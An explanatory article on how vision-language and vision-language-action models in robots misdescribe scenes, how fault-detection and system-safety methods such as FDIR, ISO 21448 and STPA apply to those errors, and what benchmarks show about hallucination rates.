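# Detecting and containing perceptual hallucinations before they become physical actions in robots

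## How a language-model robot turns a scene description into motion

A perceptual hallucination is a false description of a scene that a model presents as fact. The model may name an object that is not there, omit one that is, or get a property or relation wrong, such as placing a cup behind a kettle when it is in front. Some robots now base their movements on such descriptions, so an error that would only put a wrong sentence on a chatbot's screen can lead a robot to break a dish or injure someone.

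Control engineers have long used fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) to handle machines that receive wrong signals. They detect that something is wrong, find the faulty part, and bring the system to an acceptable state. In control engineering, the wrong signal is typically a number from a sensor, but a language-model robot can also act on a wrong statement, such as one about a kitchen shelf. Whether FDIR methods work on such a statement depends a good deal on how it reaches the motors, which varies between robots.

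Roboticists traditionally built separate modules for perception, planning and control. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the shift to single models that cover all three. General-purpose language models have meanwhile begun to operate robots through tools and code. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts research on this approach at about 1% of monthly robotics papers in early 2026 and 4.5% in October.

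### Describing the scene, then calling skills

In one common design, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text, describes what the camera shows. A planner, usually a second language model but sometimes the same one, uses this description to choose the robot's actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a VLM that the company offers to robot builders, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output.

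The description is often a list. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the developer guide to an earlier version of that model, gives an example prompt that asks for at most ten items in a photograph, each with a label and a point. The model returns labels such as "small banana", "metal measuring cup" and "bread", each with two coordinates on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000.

Longer tasks need a description that lasts across many steps, so some systems store it as a scene graph, a record of objects, their properties and the relations between them. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a VLM locates the objects and a language model, GPT-4.1, runs the task by calling tools. It calls another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to order the steps. GPT-4.1 can also edit the scene graph. When the robot takes the last object out of a box, GPT-4.1 sets the box's "contains" entry to nothing,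 and later steps rely on that text being true.

The planner acts by calling skills, which are ready-made routines that take the name of an object as input. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the Astribot S1 robot's skill for picking things up accepts either a phrase such as "orange juice" or a scene-graph entry such as "bottle_2". Control software then works out a grasp and a path and drives the joints. This software has to find the right object, but the planner has already chosen which object to use from the scene description.

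Google's tutorial *Task orchestration* gives the ER 2 model two functions for putting a blue block into an orange bowl. One moves the arm to a pair of coordinates, and the other opens or closes the gripper. The model receives a single image. In the sample run, it locates the block at (160, 440) and the bowl at (−250, 60), then issues nine calls. After each call, the program returns the status "success" regardless of what happened, and it sends no new image. The model then reports that it has picked up the block and placed it in the bowl. The functions only print a line of text and there is no robot, so the fixed reply is a fair shortcut for a tutorial. If a developer kept it on a real arm, the model would give the same report even if the bowl were empty.

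Working systems can stop an error at several points. Because the scene description is text, a program can check it before the robot moves. Pigey, the system in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), gives its planner a set of labels from an object detector and rejects any pick-up or drop command that names something else. This prevents the planner from commanding the robot to pick up a mug that the planner made up, but not one that the detector reported by mistake.

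The plan offers another chance to catch a hallucination. The planner in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025) has to write down what must be true before each action, what will be true afterwards, and a question whose answer would show whether the action worked. The skill itself may then reject the action. Pigey's skills return a reason when they fail, for example that they found no grasp or that the target is out of reach, so the planner learns why the step failed. Once the gripper has closed, a sensor that measures its width shows whether it is holding anything. The Astribot S1 software adds an evaluation that the planner cannot skip, because the surrounding program starts it.

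By then, the arm has already moved. Dong and colleagues regard judging whether a step has succeeded as the weakest point of this division of labour, and they note that earlier systems, mostly from before 2026, treated a skill as finished when it returned. In a variant of the design, the model writes a short program instead of calling skills one at a time. This changes little when the scene description is false, because the program will still act on the wrong assumption.

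### From images straight to movement

The other common design leaves out the description. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and puts out robot movements. According to Li and colleagues, modern VLAs share the same three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of number vectors, one for each patch of the picture. A language backbone, which is a large language model, combines these with the instruction and in many systems with readings of the robot's own joints. An action decoder converts the result into commands, either one token at a time, much as a language model picks words, or as a whole set of continuous values. Written out, the model is a conditional probability:

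p(action now | images so far, joint readings so far, instruction)

No term in this expression stands for a list of objects, and the usual training does not require the model to produce one. Most VLAs learn by imitating recordings of people or programs carrying out tasks, and the training objective measures how well the model reproduces the recorded movements. A VLA may well represent the mug on the counter in its internal numbers, but it does not have to do so in a form that anyone can read.

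Many VLAs also predict a short run of future actions, called a chunk, from one observation because this gives smoother motion. The model in *π*0.6* (2025) has a separate "action expert" of 860 million parameters, attached to a VLM of about four billion, and produces joint angles and gripper commands at 50 Hz. At that rate, a chunk of fifty commands would last one second. If the robot runs the whole chunk, a bowl that the model missed at the start stays undetected for the full second.

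Engineers can stop an error in a VLA mainly at its inputs and outputs. They can check the images and the instruction before the model processes them, check the commands before the motors carry them out, or monitor the motion itself through force and position sensors. The model's intermediate values are a large set of unlabeled numbers, so if it overlooks a glass bowl, engineers have no list of detected objects that would show the omission.

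Recent systems often combine the two designs. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a VLM orchestrator breaks a task such as packing a suitcase for London into steps, sends each step as a sentence to a VLA, and judges when to go on to the next. Google has since released new versions of both models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists the handling of tools among the main advances of the newer VLM. The current VLA dates from November, when *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented it as the company's most capable. Dong and colleagues point out that the VLM answers more slowly than the robot moves, so the VLA keeps going in the meantime, and a step can fail without anyone noticing.

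The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can also write out its next step before it moves, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand. Its developers say this makes the model more transparent, and it does. But the text is about the next movement, so it mentions the ball the robot is about to grasp and may leave out a bowl that nobody asked about.

A third arrangement appeared in 2026, when evaluations showed the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issuing low-level robot commands directly. Dong and colleagues add that such models are still worse at handling objects than at most other things. Developers trying to stop errors can ask these models for readable text about the scene, but a robot without a skill library loses the refusals that skills provide, such as a message that no grasp was found.

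### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a worn seal or a programming mistake. An error is the incorrect state that the fault produces inside the system, such as a pressure that is too low. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering the service its users rely on. A fault can lie dormant for years without producing an error, and an error can pass without leading to a failure. This gives FDIR a chance to detect signs of a fault and act before it causes a failure.

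An aircraft elevator shows the sequence from fault to error to failure. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. On a large aircraft, several hydraulic actuators move it, and more than one hydraulic system supplies them. If a seal in one of these systems begins to leak, the leaking seal is the fault and the low pressure is the error. The failure occurs if the elevator no longer follows the pilot's commands.

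Detection means establishing that something is wrong. The controller may look for a pattern in the readings that matches a known fault, or it may compare the readings with the values predicted by a model of the hydraulics and raise the alarm if the difference, called the residual, is large. Isolation in FDIR means identifying the kind of fault and its location, not disconnecting anything. Here, the fault is in hydraulic system 1 and not, for example, in the pressure sensor. Recovery is what the controller does next. In one design of this sort, a truth table sets out the reaction to each fault, and the controller responds to a fault in hydraulic system 1 by switching off the left inner actuator. Other actuators, some of them previously on standby, can then take over the work.

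Standard recoveries include switching off a faulty part, switching to a spare, and putting the whole system into a safe mode, a restricted way of operating that is meant to prevent harm. A spacecraft may have to stay in safe mode until people on the ground understand the problem.

### The jug, the mug, the bowl and the bleach

For example, someone might ask a robot arm in a kitchen to move a jug from the counter to a shelf. The robot's camera records colour and depth (the distance to whatever appears at each point in the picture), and a sensor in its wrist measures the forces on the hand. A VLM lists what is on the counter and the shelf, and a planner turns the list into calls to a picking skill and a placing skill. Three things can go wrong with the list.

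In case A, the VLM reports a mug in front of the jug when there is no mug. The planner therefore makes clearing the mug the first step, and the arm reaches for an empty patch of counter. *HEAL* (2025), a study of hallucinations in robots and simulated agents that run on language models, describes how an agent that hallucinates an object may search for it or try to handle it, which can lead to a navigation error, a failed task or unsafe behaviour.

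In case B, a glass bowl stands on the shelf, but the VLM leaves it off its list. The depth camera misses it too, because its light passes through the glass and it records the distance to the wall behind. Both the list and the depth measurements therefore show the shelf as free. The arm lowers the jug onto the bowl, and the wrist sensor is the first to detect the bowl, at the moment of contact.

In case C, the VLM labels the jug as holding water when it holds bleach. The robot correctly picks up the jug, carries it across and sets it down. The harm comes later if the robot keeps a scene graph, because the jug will still be listed as containing water when somebody asks the robot to pour a drink.

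Google DeepMind prohibits using its VLM for safety-critical work, which includes any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A domestic kitchen is arguably such an area, and the presence of bleach is a strong reason to treat it as one.

In all three cases, a false statement such as "There is a mug in front of the jug" reads the same as a true one. Each object in Google's sample list has a label and a point, but no field for uncertainty. The planner may also have no other information about the scene. *LERa* (2025), which proposes a way for robots to revise their plans after a failed action, observes that several earlier methods rely solely on text, such as a vision system's list of objects, and that this text does not fully capture the scene. LERa itself uses the raw camera image, but only after an action has failed.

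A program can reject some false statements by looking them up in a table. *HEAL* describes a model that was instructed to arrange the chairs and set a chair's state to "arranged", although the only permitted states were clean, free, grabbed and occupied. The three kitchen descriptions are harder to catch because mugs do stand on counters, shelves are often empty, and a jug of clear liquid usually does hold water. A planner's knowledge of ordinary kitchens won't help it detect these errors, since all three descriptions are consistent with that knowledge.

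## Whether a hallucination counts as a fault

All three kitchen cases are perceptual hallucinations, because in each the VLM outputs a false description as fact. It lists a mug that isn't there, misses the glass bowl and gets the contents of the jug wrong. Missing an object is an error only if the list was meant to be complete, but a planner that finds no bowl on the list will treat the shelf as free. The omission therefore has the same effect on the robot as the false statement "there is nothing on the shelf".

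Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on whether it is true, not on how the model arrived at it. If the jug had held water, the same label from the same image would have been correct. "Clear liquid, contents unknown" would not be a hallucination in either case. Everyday usage is different. *HEAL* cites a common definition of hallucination as an apparent perception without an external stimulus, which fits the mug but not the bowl or the bleach, because those are really there.

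### Planner errors and sensor failures

Researchers also use the word "hallucination" for mistakes a planner makes after receiving a correct description. In *HEAL*, a language model gets the scene as text, and any object in its output that is not in that text counts as hallucinated. If the model is told to put the knives in the dishwasher but the kitchen has no dishwasher, it may plan to use one anyway, and the robot could end up putting the knives in an empty cabinet. A program can catch this error by looking up "dishwasher" in the scene list. But the mug in case A would pass the same check because it is on the list.

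Sensor failures happen before the model processes the image. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) catalogue what can go wrong with a vehicle's cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners). Their list includes dead pixels, cracked lenses, fog, misalignment and firmware errors, but nothing that happens once an AI model starts to interpret the data. A VLM can hallucinate even when the camera image is perfect.

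Case B involves both the sensor and the model. The depth camera is not broken, and a new one of the same type would also miss the glass. The VLM makes a separate error when it leaves the bowl out of its description of the colour image.

### Movements that break physical constraints

In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) use "action hallucination" for a movement that violates physical or environmental constraints, such as pushing the gripper through a solid object or bending a joint past its limit. They argue that some VLAs will produce such movements no matter how much data their developers collect.

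The argument concerns VLAs that convert the robot's situation and a random noise vector, z, into an action. A small change in z produces a small change in the action. Suppose a robot has to reach a microwave behind a kitchen island, and its training recordings show people walking round the island on both sides. Some values of z will then produce a path to the left and others a path to the right. If z changes gradually from a "left" value to a "right" value, the path also shifts gradually, and somewhere on the way it runs through the island. The values of z that send the robot into the island fill a whole region, so the model has a real chance of drawing one of them.

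Soh and Lim also derive a minimum rate for these errors. This minimum depends on W, the width of the forbidden margin around each group of valid actions, and L, a limit on how fast the action can change as z changes. If W is a tenth of L and a model with normally distributed noise splits its valid attempts evenly between two routes, their formula gives a minimum of about 8% invalid actions. The model can get below this minimum by switching more abruptly between routes or by taking one route more often.

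In tasks that involve contact, such as putting a peg in a hole, the robot has to choose from a very thin band of valid movements, and a model that spreads its output smoothly will mostly miss that band. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each step has at most a 99% chance of making valid progress, a 100-step task succeeds at most 37% of the time.

Soh and Lim assume that the model knows the true state of the scene, to keep perceptual errors out of the analysis, and they leave perception to future work. Their results therefore do not depend on poor vision, and their proofs do not show how often a VLM misses a bowl. The result about the island also requires a smooth mapping from noise to action. A planner that chooses left or right before the VLA starts to move avoids the problem, but it must make a valid choice.

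In case A, the arm reaches for an empty patch of counter, which is pointless but physically possible. In case C, it moves the bleach without breaking any constraint and completes the task. Only case B, where the arm lowers the jug onto the bowl, is also an action hallucination. A monitor that checked only whether movements were physically possible would let cases A and C through.

### What FDIR has to assume

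The case for using FDIR on hallucinations rests on four premises:

- The component has a nominal behaviour, meaning a standard for what it should do.
- The error is a departure from that behaviour.
- The departure leaves a trace that the rest of the system can observe.
- Engineers can list the possible faults in advance and prepare a reaction to each.

All four hold for a leaking seal in an aircraft's hydraulics. The normal pressure range is known, the leak lowers the pressure below that range, a sensor registers the drop, and the truth table has an entry for it.

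Developers do not build a VLM to a specification that requires true descriptions, though that is the obvious standard for one. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce errors on a set of examples, but rarely eliminates those errors. Developers can still write a requirement for the finished model. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" driving system, which takes over in motorway traffic jams. They give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m and measure the distance along the road to within 1 m. They add that no current perception system can meet this requirement every time.

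The mug is the easiest kitchen case to cover with a requirement, which is that the list must not include objects that are not there. The bowl is harder because no list can name everything on a shelf. Google's sample prompt asks for at most ten items, so a model that left out an eleventh would be following instructions. The developer would have to require the list to include every object in the space that the jug will pass through.

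A photograph can't show whether the jug holds bleach or water, so requiring the model to identify the contents correctly is unrealistic. It would be more realistic to require the model to mark a container's contents as unknown unless a printed label or a person has identified them. Answering "water" without that identification would then be a clear violation, even if the jug did hold water.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

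A model that gives a false description is not doing what it should, but it is arguably still working as its developers built it. Two safety standards for road vehicles use this distinction to divide hazards. The standards do not govern kitchen robots, but the distinction applies equally well to those robots.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail, and the first edition's scope excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems (ISO, 2011). According to Werling and colleagues, the current edition, from 2018, likewise assumes that the specified function is safe. In their example, a car drives into a pothole at full speed. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down on a bad road, this is not a malfunction, and the standard does not require any protection against it.

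ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was written to cover what this leaves out. It applies to hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which can lie in the specification or in the performance. The pothole is an example of an insufficient specification. A detector that misses a pedestrian even though its hardware and code run correctly is an example of insufficient performance.

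By these definitions, a hallucinating VLM has not malfunctioned, because the chip computes correctly and the model's parameters are as its developers left them. The invented mug is a performance insufficiency in the VLM, and the missed bowl is one in both the VLM and the depth camera. The bleach error is arguably an insufficient specification if nobody required the system to treat unknown contents as unknown.

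The difference matters most for recovery. Replacing a leaking seal restores normal pressure, but restarting a VLM or switching to an identical copy keeps the same parameters, so the model may well hallucinate the same mug from the same image.

Werling and colleagues report that ISO 21448 separates insufficiencies from faults because the two call for different measures. They accept that the measures differ but consider the separation a poor fit for cars that cannot rely on a driver to step in. Engineers have to keep two sets of analyses consistent even though much of the development work is the same, so BMW put both into one framework. In a footnote, they add that misdetecting a pedestrian is "certainly not" the intended behaviour of the system.

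Many perception researchers use "fault" for both. Possenti and colleagues say that using the word broadly is common practice in their field, and they apply it to fog as well as to broken lenses. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, extend it to a neural network that runs without any hardware or software error but gives a wrong answer because the image is unlike its training data. They separate possible failures in the parts of a perception system from possible failures in what those parts produce. For an object detector, the first kind includes receiving an unfamiliar image, and the second includes missing or misclassifying an object. They separate the two because engineers can rarely measure whether a detector is failing, but can test whether its output is plausible and agrees with other outputs.

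This answer works well for detection, because an alarm has to respond to a wrong output whether or not anything has broken. Engineers have also built detectors specifically for insufficiencies. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes one by Hacker and Seewig for a network that recognises traffic signs. Isolation, however, comes to mean identifying which output the robot should distrust, since there may be no part to replace.

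### Traces and lists

The evidence against a hallucination has to come from outside the description. In case A, the depth camera measures a flat counter where the mug should be, and a program could detect this before the arm moves. In case B, the depth camera's readings match the list. A closer look at the colour image might reveal the rim of the bowl, but otherwise there is no sign of the bowl until the jug touches the glass.

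In case C, none of the robot's sensors can distinguish bleach from water. The wrist sensor could weigh the jug, but the two liquids weigh nearly the same. The error may go unnoticed until somebody drinks from the jug. This limit is specific to this robot, and a readable label on the jug or a question to its owner would supply the missing evidence.

Engineers can easily list the few kinds of hallucination, but listing the situations that cause them is much harder. Possenti and colleagues wrote 94 routines that simulate particular sensor faults, but nobody could write a comparable set for everything a VLM might mistake for a mug. The National Academies attribute part of the difficulty to the number of values in an image, which is so large that, compared pixel by pixel, every new image is far from every training image. It is therefore hard to say which situations the training covered, and harder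 still for general-purpose models, whose range of use has no clear boundary.

Engineers can detect some hallucinations and limit their harm without a complete list of causes. A program that compares the scene description with the depth measurements can detect that the mug is missing, whatever caused the VLM to report it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. In the kitchen, a limit on how hard the arm can press down gives the bowl some protection, even if nobody knows why the scene description omitted it.

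Dulac and colleagues nevertheless rank protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, which here would mean not keeping bleach in a jug.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, questions the assumption that accidents come from failed components. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that safety is a control problem. Engineers have to keep the whole system out of hazardous states, and components that all work as designed can still interact to produce one.

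A controller, whether a person or a program, chooses its actions using what Leveson calls a process model, which represents the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback keeps the model up to date. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the controller may do something dangerous that would have been reasonable if the model were accurate.

*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent, as planned. The footpad sensors picked up the resulting vibration, which was within their design specification, and sent a brief signal to the computer, as required. The computer's process model now indicated that the lander was on the ground, so the computer shut down the engines, as specified. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

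Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. An automatic system designed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, closed the route to it. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

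The belief about the catalyst, much like the word "water" in case C, was a claim about a substance that everything afterwards relied on and nobody checked again. In Leveson's terms, the scene graph is part of the planner's process model. The VLM may be performing at its usual accuracy when it labels the jug. The planner follows the scene graph correctly, and the arm carries the jug without spilling. Someone could still be given bleach to drink even if each component passed its own tests.

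Her account of software fits a VLM less well. She writes that software does not "fail" unless the computer does, and that it causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a system where that is unsafe. Nobody intended the VLM to report a mug that was not there. Its errors occur at some rate, like random hardware failures, but every copy of the model shares them, as it would a design flaw.

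There is also little evidence on how well Leveson's methods work compared with older ones, as she acknowledges. The comparison she considers most useful covers only one fertiliser plant. An experienced team there used HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation, and came up with 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire.

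Leveson wants engineers to keep checking components but to start from the losses they need to prevent. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works backwards from those losses. Engineers identify the hazards, draw the control loops, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three machine-learning systems because analyses of individual parts, such as the model or its training data, miss hazards that arise between them.

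For the jug, the unsafe action is pouring a drink from a container whose contents nobody has confirmed. Engineers can build a check into the pouring skill so that the robot asks a person to confirm the contents first. The check would work even if the VLM kept labelling bleach as water. Testing the VLM alone would not have shown engineers where to put the check.

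## How often models misdescribe scenes

How much checking a robot needs depends partly on how often its model misdescribes a scene. That rate varies with the model, the scene and the wording of the request, and each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) measures a different kind of mistake. The best models of late 2026 correctly answer more than 90% of simple questions about pictures, but when models of the same generation have to explore and map a whole building, they still omit real objects or add false ones.

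### CHAIR and POPE

Researchers devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018 to score image captions. It is the share of the objects a model mentions that are not in the picture:

CHAIR = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Suppose the VLM in the kitchen lists a jug, a mug, a kettle, a toaster and a sink, but there is no mug. One of the five objects is invented, so CHAIR is 20%. If the VLM adds five real objects, the score falls to 10%, although the mug is still on the list. *HEAL* points out this dependence on length. The missing glass bowl does not affect the score, because CHAIR doesn't count objects the model leaves out.

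POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from 2023, avoids the problem of length by asking fixed yes/no questions such as "Is there a bowl in the image?" *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the most common version, which uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects can be random ones, the most common ones in the collection, or the ones that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last kind is hardest for a model that guesses from context.

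For example, POPE might ask about three objects that are in a photograph (a bottle, a bowl and a sink) and three that are not (a cup, an oven and a refrigerator). Suppose a model says yes to the bottle, the sink and the cup, and no to the rest. Two of its three "yes" answers are right, so its precision is 67%. It found two of the three objects that were there, so its recall is also 67%. POPE's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is 67% too. The model wrongly says yes to one of the three absent objects, or 33%.

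Some of POPE's answers are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and another 4.3% were ambiguous. The original annotators had, for example, mistaken parsley for broccoli and overlooked people behind glass. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024), which made an earlier correction, reports a plate labelled as a bowl.

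Correcting these errors nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models when the absent objects were random. In the average over all three versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth out of 17 models. Many models still get more than 90% of both kinds of question right with the corrected labels, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a similar test with more difficult absent objects.

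CHAIR and POPE are now mainly of historical interest as tests of the best models, though researchers still borrow their formulas. Newer benchmarks repeat each question, make the model mark where an object is, or change the picture or the wording to find the cause of an error.

### Planners that invent objects

*HEAL* applied both formulas to household planners. Its researchers tested 12 language models in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, with 2,574 prompts. Each prompt contained a task and a list of the objects in the scene with their states. The model had to write down the goals of the task in symbolic form, such as "soap inside washing machine". The researchers started from ordinary prompts and introduced four kinds of mismatch between task and scene:

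- **Distractor:** the task mentions an extra object that is not in the scene.
- **Missing object:** the scene lacks something the task requires.
- **Synonym:** the scene list uses a different word from the task, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- **Contradiction:** the scene comes from an unrelated task, so nothing the robot needs is there.

The table gives the percentage of mentioned objects that two of the models invented, before and after these changes.

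| Model and environment | Ordinary prompt | Distractor | Missing object | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VirtualHome | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, VirtualHome | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BEHAVIOR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 12.6 |

Models had the most trouble when the task contradicted the scene. The right response was an empty plan, but most models tried to do the task anyway. One model, asked to put a book on a shelf in a scene that contained only a scanner, a table and a floor, wrote the goal "book on top of shelf". Reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 18.4% of the objects it mentioned in VirtualHome's contradictory scenes, about half its usual rate, but it did worse with synonyms.

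Some of the errors in the table are fairly harmless. One task included an instruction not to bump into a printer that wasn't in the scene, and the model set the goal of not touching it, which *HEAL* counts as a hallucination. *HEAL* also counts "bucket" as a hallucination when the list has "pail". Both words refer to an object that is there, though a skill that needs the exact name could still fail. A plan can also be wrong without containing any invented object. When a scene had no washing machine, a model turned on the shower instead.

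The researchers also tried to get three smaller models to correct themselves. General advice helped somewhat, and naming the invented objects usually helped more. In VirtualHome, naming them reduced Llama-3-8B's rate from 25.6% to 2.3% for distractors, but only from 38.5% to 17.2% for contradictions. Gemma-2-9B still invented 38.2% of its objects in contradictory scenes, down from 52.6%. A program that relied on the VLM's own list could not name the mug in the kitchen as invented, because the mug is on that list.

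A small additional test compared images with text descriptions of the scene, using three VLMs and only the distractor prompts. Qwen-VL-7B mentioned the absent object in 31.8% of cases when given only the image, 30.3% when given only the text, and 24.4% when given both. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 36.7%, 33.0% and 24.1%. However, the text was accurate. If a VLM had written it and included a mug that wasn't there, adding the text to the image could have increased these errors.

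The main tests in *HEAL* supplied the scene as text, so they measure how often planners invent objects more than how often VLMs misread a camera image. The prompts were also meant to provoke errors, so GPT-4o would not invent a third of its objects in ordinary use. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, and their developers have since replaced both several times.

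### Poor sight and misleading text

A VLM may overlook a bowl on a shelf because it cannot make out the bowl, or because the prompt suggests that the shelf is empty. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two causes separately. The team used an image generator to make 124 scenes, each with one object that is present but out of place, and then edited out an object that would normally be there. The model has to say whether each of the two objects is in the picture.

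To test the influence of text, the researchers kept the picture the same and added a sentence that contradicted it with growing certainty, from "I suspect there is no" to "I am certain there is no" such object. To test vision, they kept the wording neutral and cropped the picture, first to the object and its neighbours and then to the object alone. An error that appears only with the added sentence comes from the text, while one that disappears in the close-up suggests that the model had trouble finding the object in the full scene.

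The three commercial models had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. The rates below cover all the questions, including those with misleading sentences.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects missed | "Yes" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 19.5% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% |

In the kitchen, a model with GPT-5.2's error pattern would miss more bowls, while one with Gemini 3 Flash's would report more mugs that aren't there. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal when the arm is holding a heavy jug.

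Close-ups helped most models, but GPT-5.2 still missed the object in 12.5% of them. Models that were good at spotting objects were not always good at resisting misleading text. InstructBLIP-7B, a much older model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on the close-ups. But it scored 8 for resisting the added text, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2, on a scale where 100 means no errors at any level of pressure.

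A robot's VLM often receives text along with the image, such as the user's instruction or earlier entries from the scene graph. If an entry describes a shelf as empty, the model may be less likely to report a bowl on it. Wang and colleagues did not test scene graphs, and most of their pictures were artificial, but they found the same trends in a smaller set based on 50 real photographs.

### One correct answer and sixteen

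Robots see the same kinds of scene repeatedly, so a model that is usually right may still be wrong often in a week. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with pictures. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

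On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their calculated chance of getting all four versions right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row, averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest chance at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth at 80.5%.

The gap comes largely from how the scores are calculated. Suppose a model always answers three versions correctly and gets the fourth right on five of its six tries. Its single-try accuracy for the group is 95.8%. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those six tries avoid the wrong answer, so its score for the group is 5/15, or 33%.

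On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Asking a robot's VLM the same question twice could expose some of the occasional errors, but it would not help with a bowl that the model misses every time.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Overlapping or partly out-of-sight objects contributed to 16% of the cases where a model failed a question. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it on 84% of them.

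Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for repeated accuracy by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks. Most of the wrong answers showed no sign of doubt. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures do not show whether hedging would be a useful warning of error.

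Models probably do worse on this exam than they would on ordinary pictures, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in vision on its 2,876 questions, which people can answer easily.

### Finding objects and mapping buildings

A robot arm needs a mug's location to pick it up, and showing where the mug is is harder for a model than answering "yes" to a question about it. *EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 80 VLMs on 6,661 examples in which the model usually has to mark a region of an image. The 23 tasks include finding objects, paths across a floor and places to put things down. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 54.8 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored 50.2.

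The models counted targets almost as well as people when there was exactly one, but did much worse when there were several or none. The researchers suspect this is partly because most training examples pair a description with exactly one object. A model trained on such examples may mark something as the mug even when there is no mug.

Shan and colleagues also showed how such errors affect a robot. In a simulated grasping test, Gemini 3 located the target in 80% of trials when the instruction named it, as in "cookie box". The rate fell to 45.5% when the instruction described the object indirectly, as in "the red object pointed to by the scissors". With the object's outline as a guide, the same change in instructions reduced successful grasps from 75% to 44%. When the arm received the true location, it succeeded 90% of the time with either kind of instruction, so the arm itself did not cause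 the drop.

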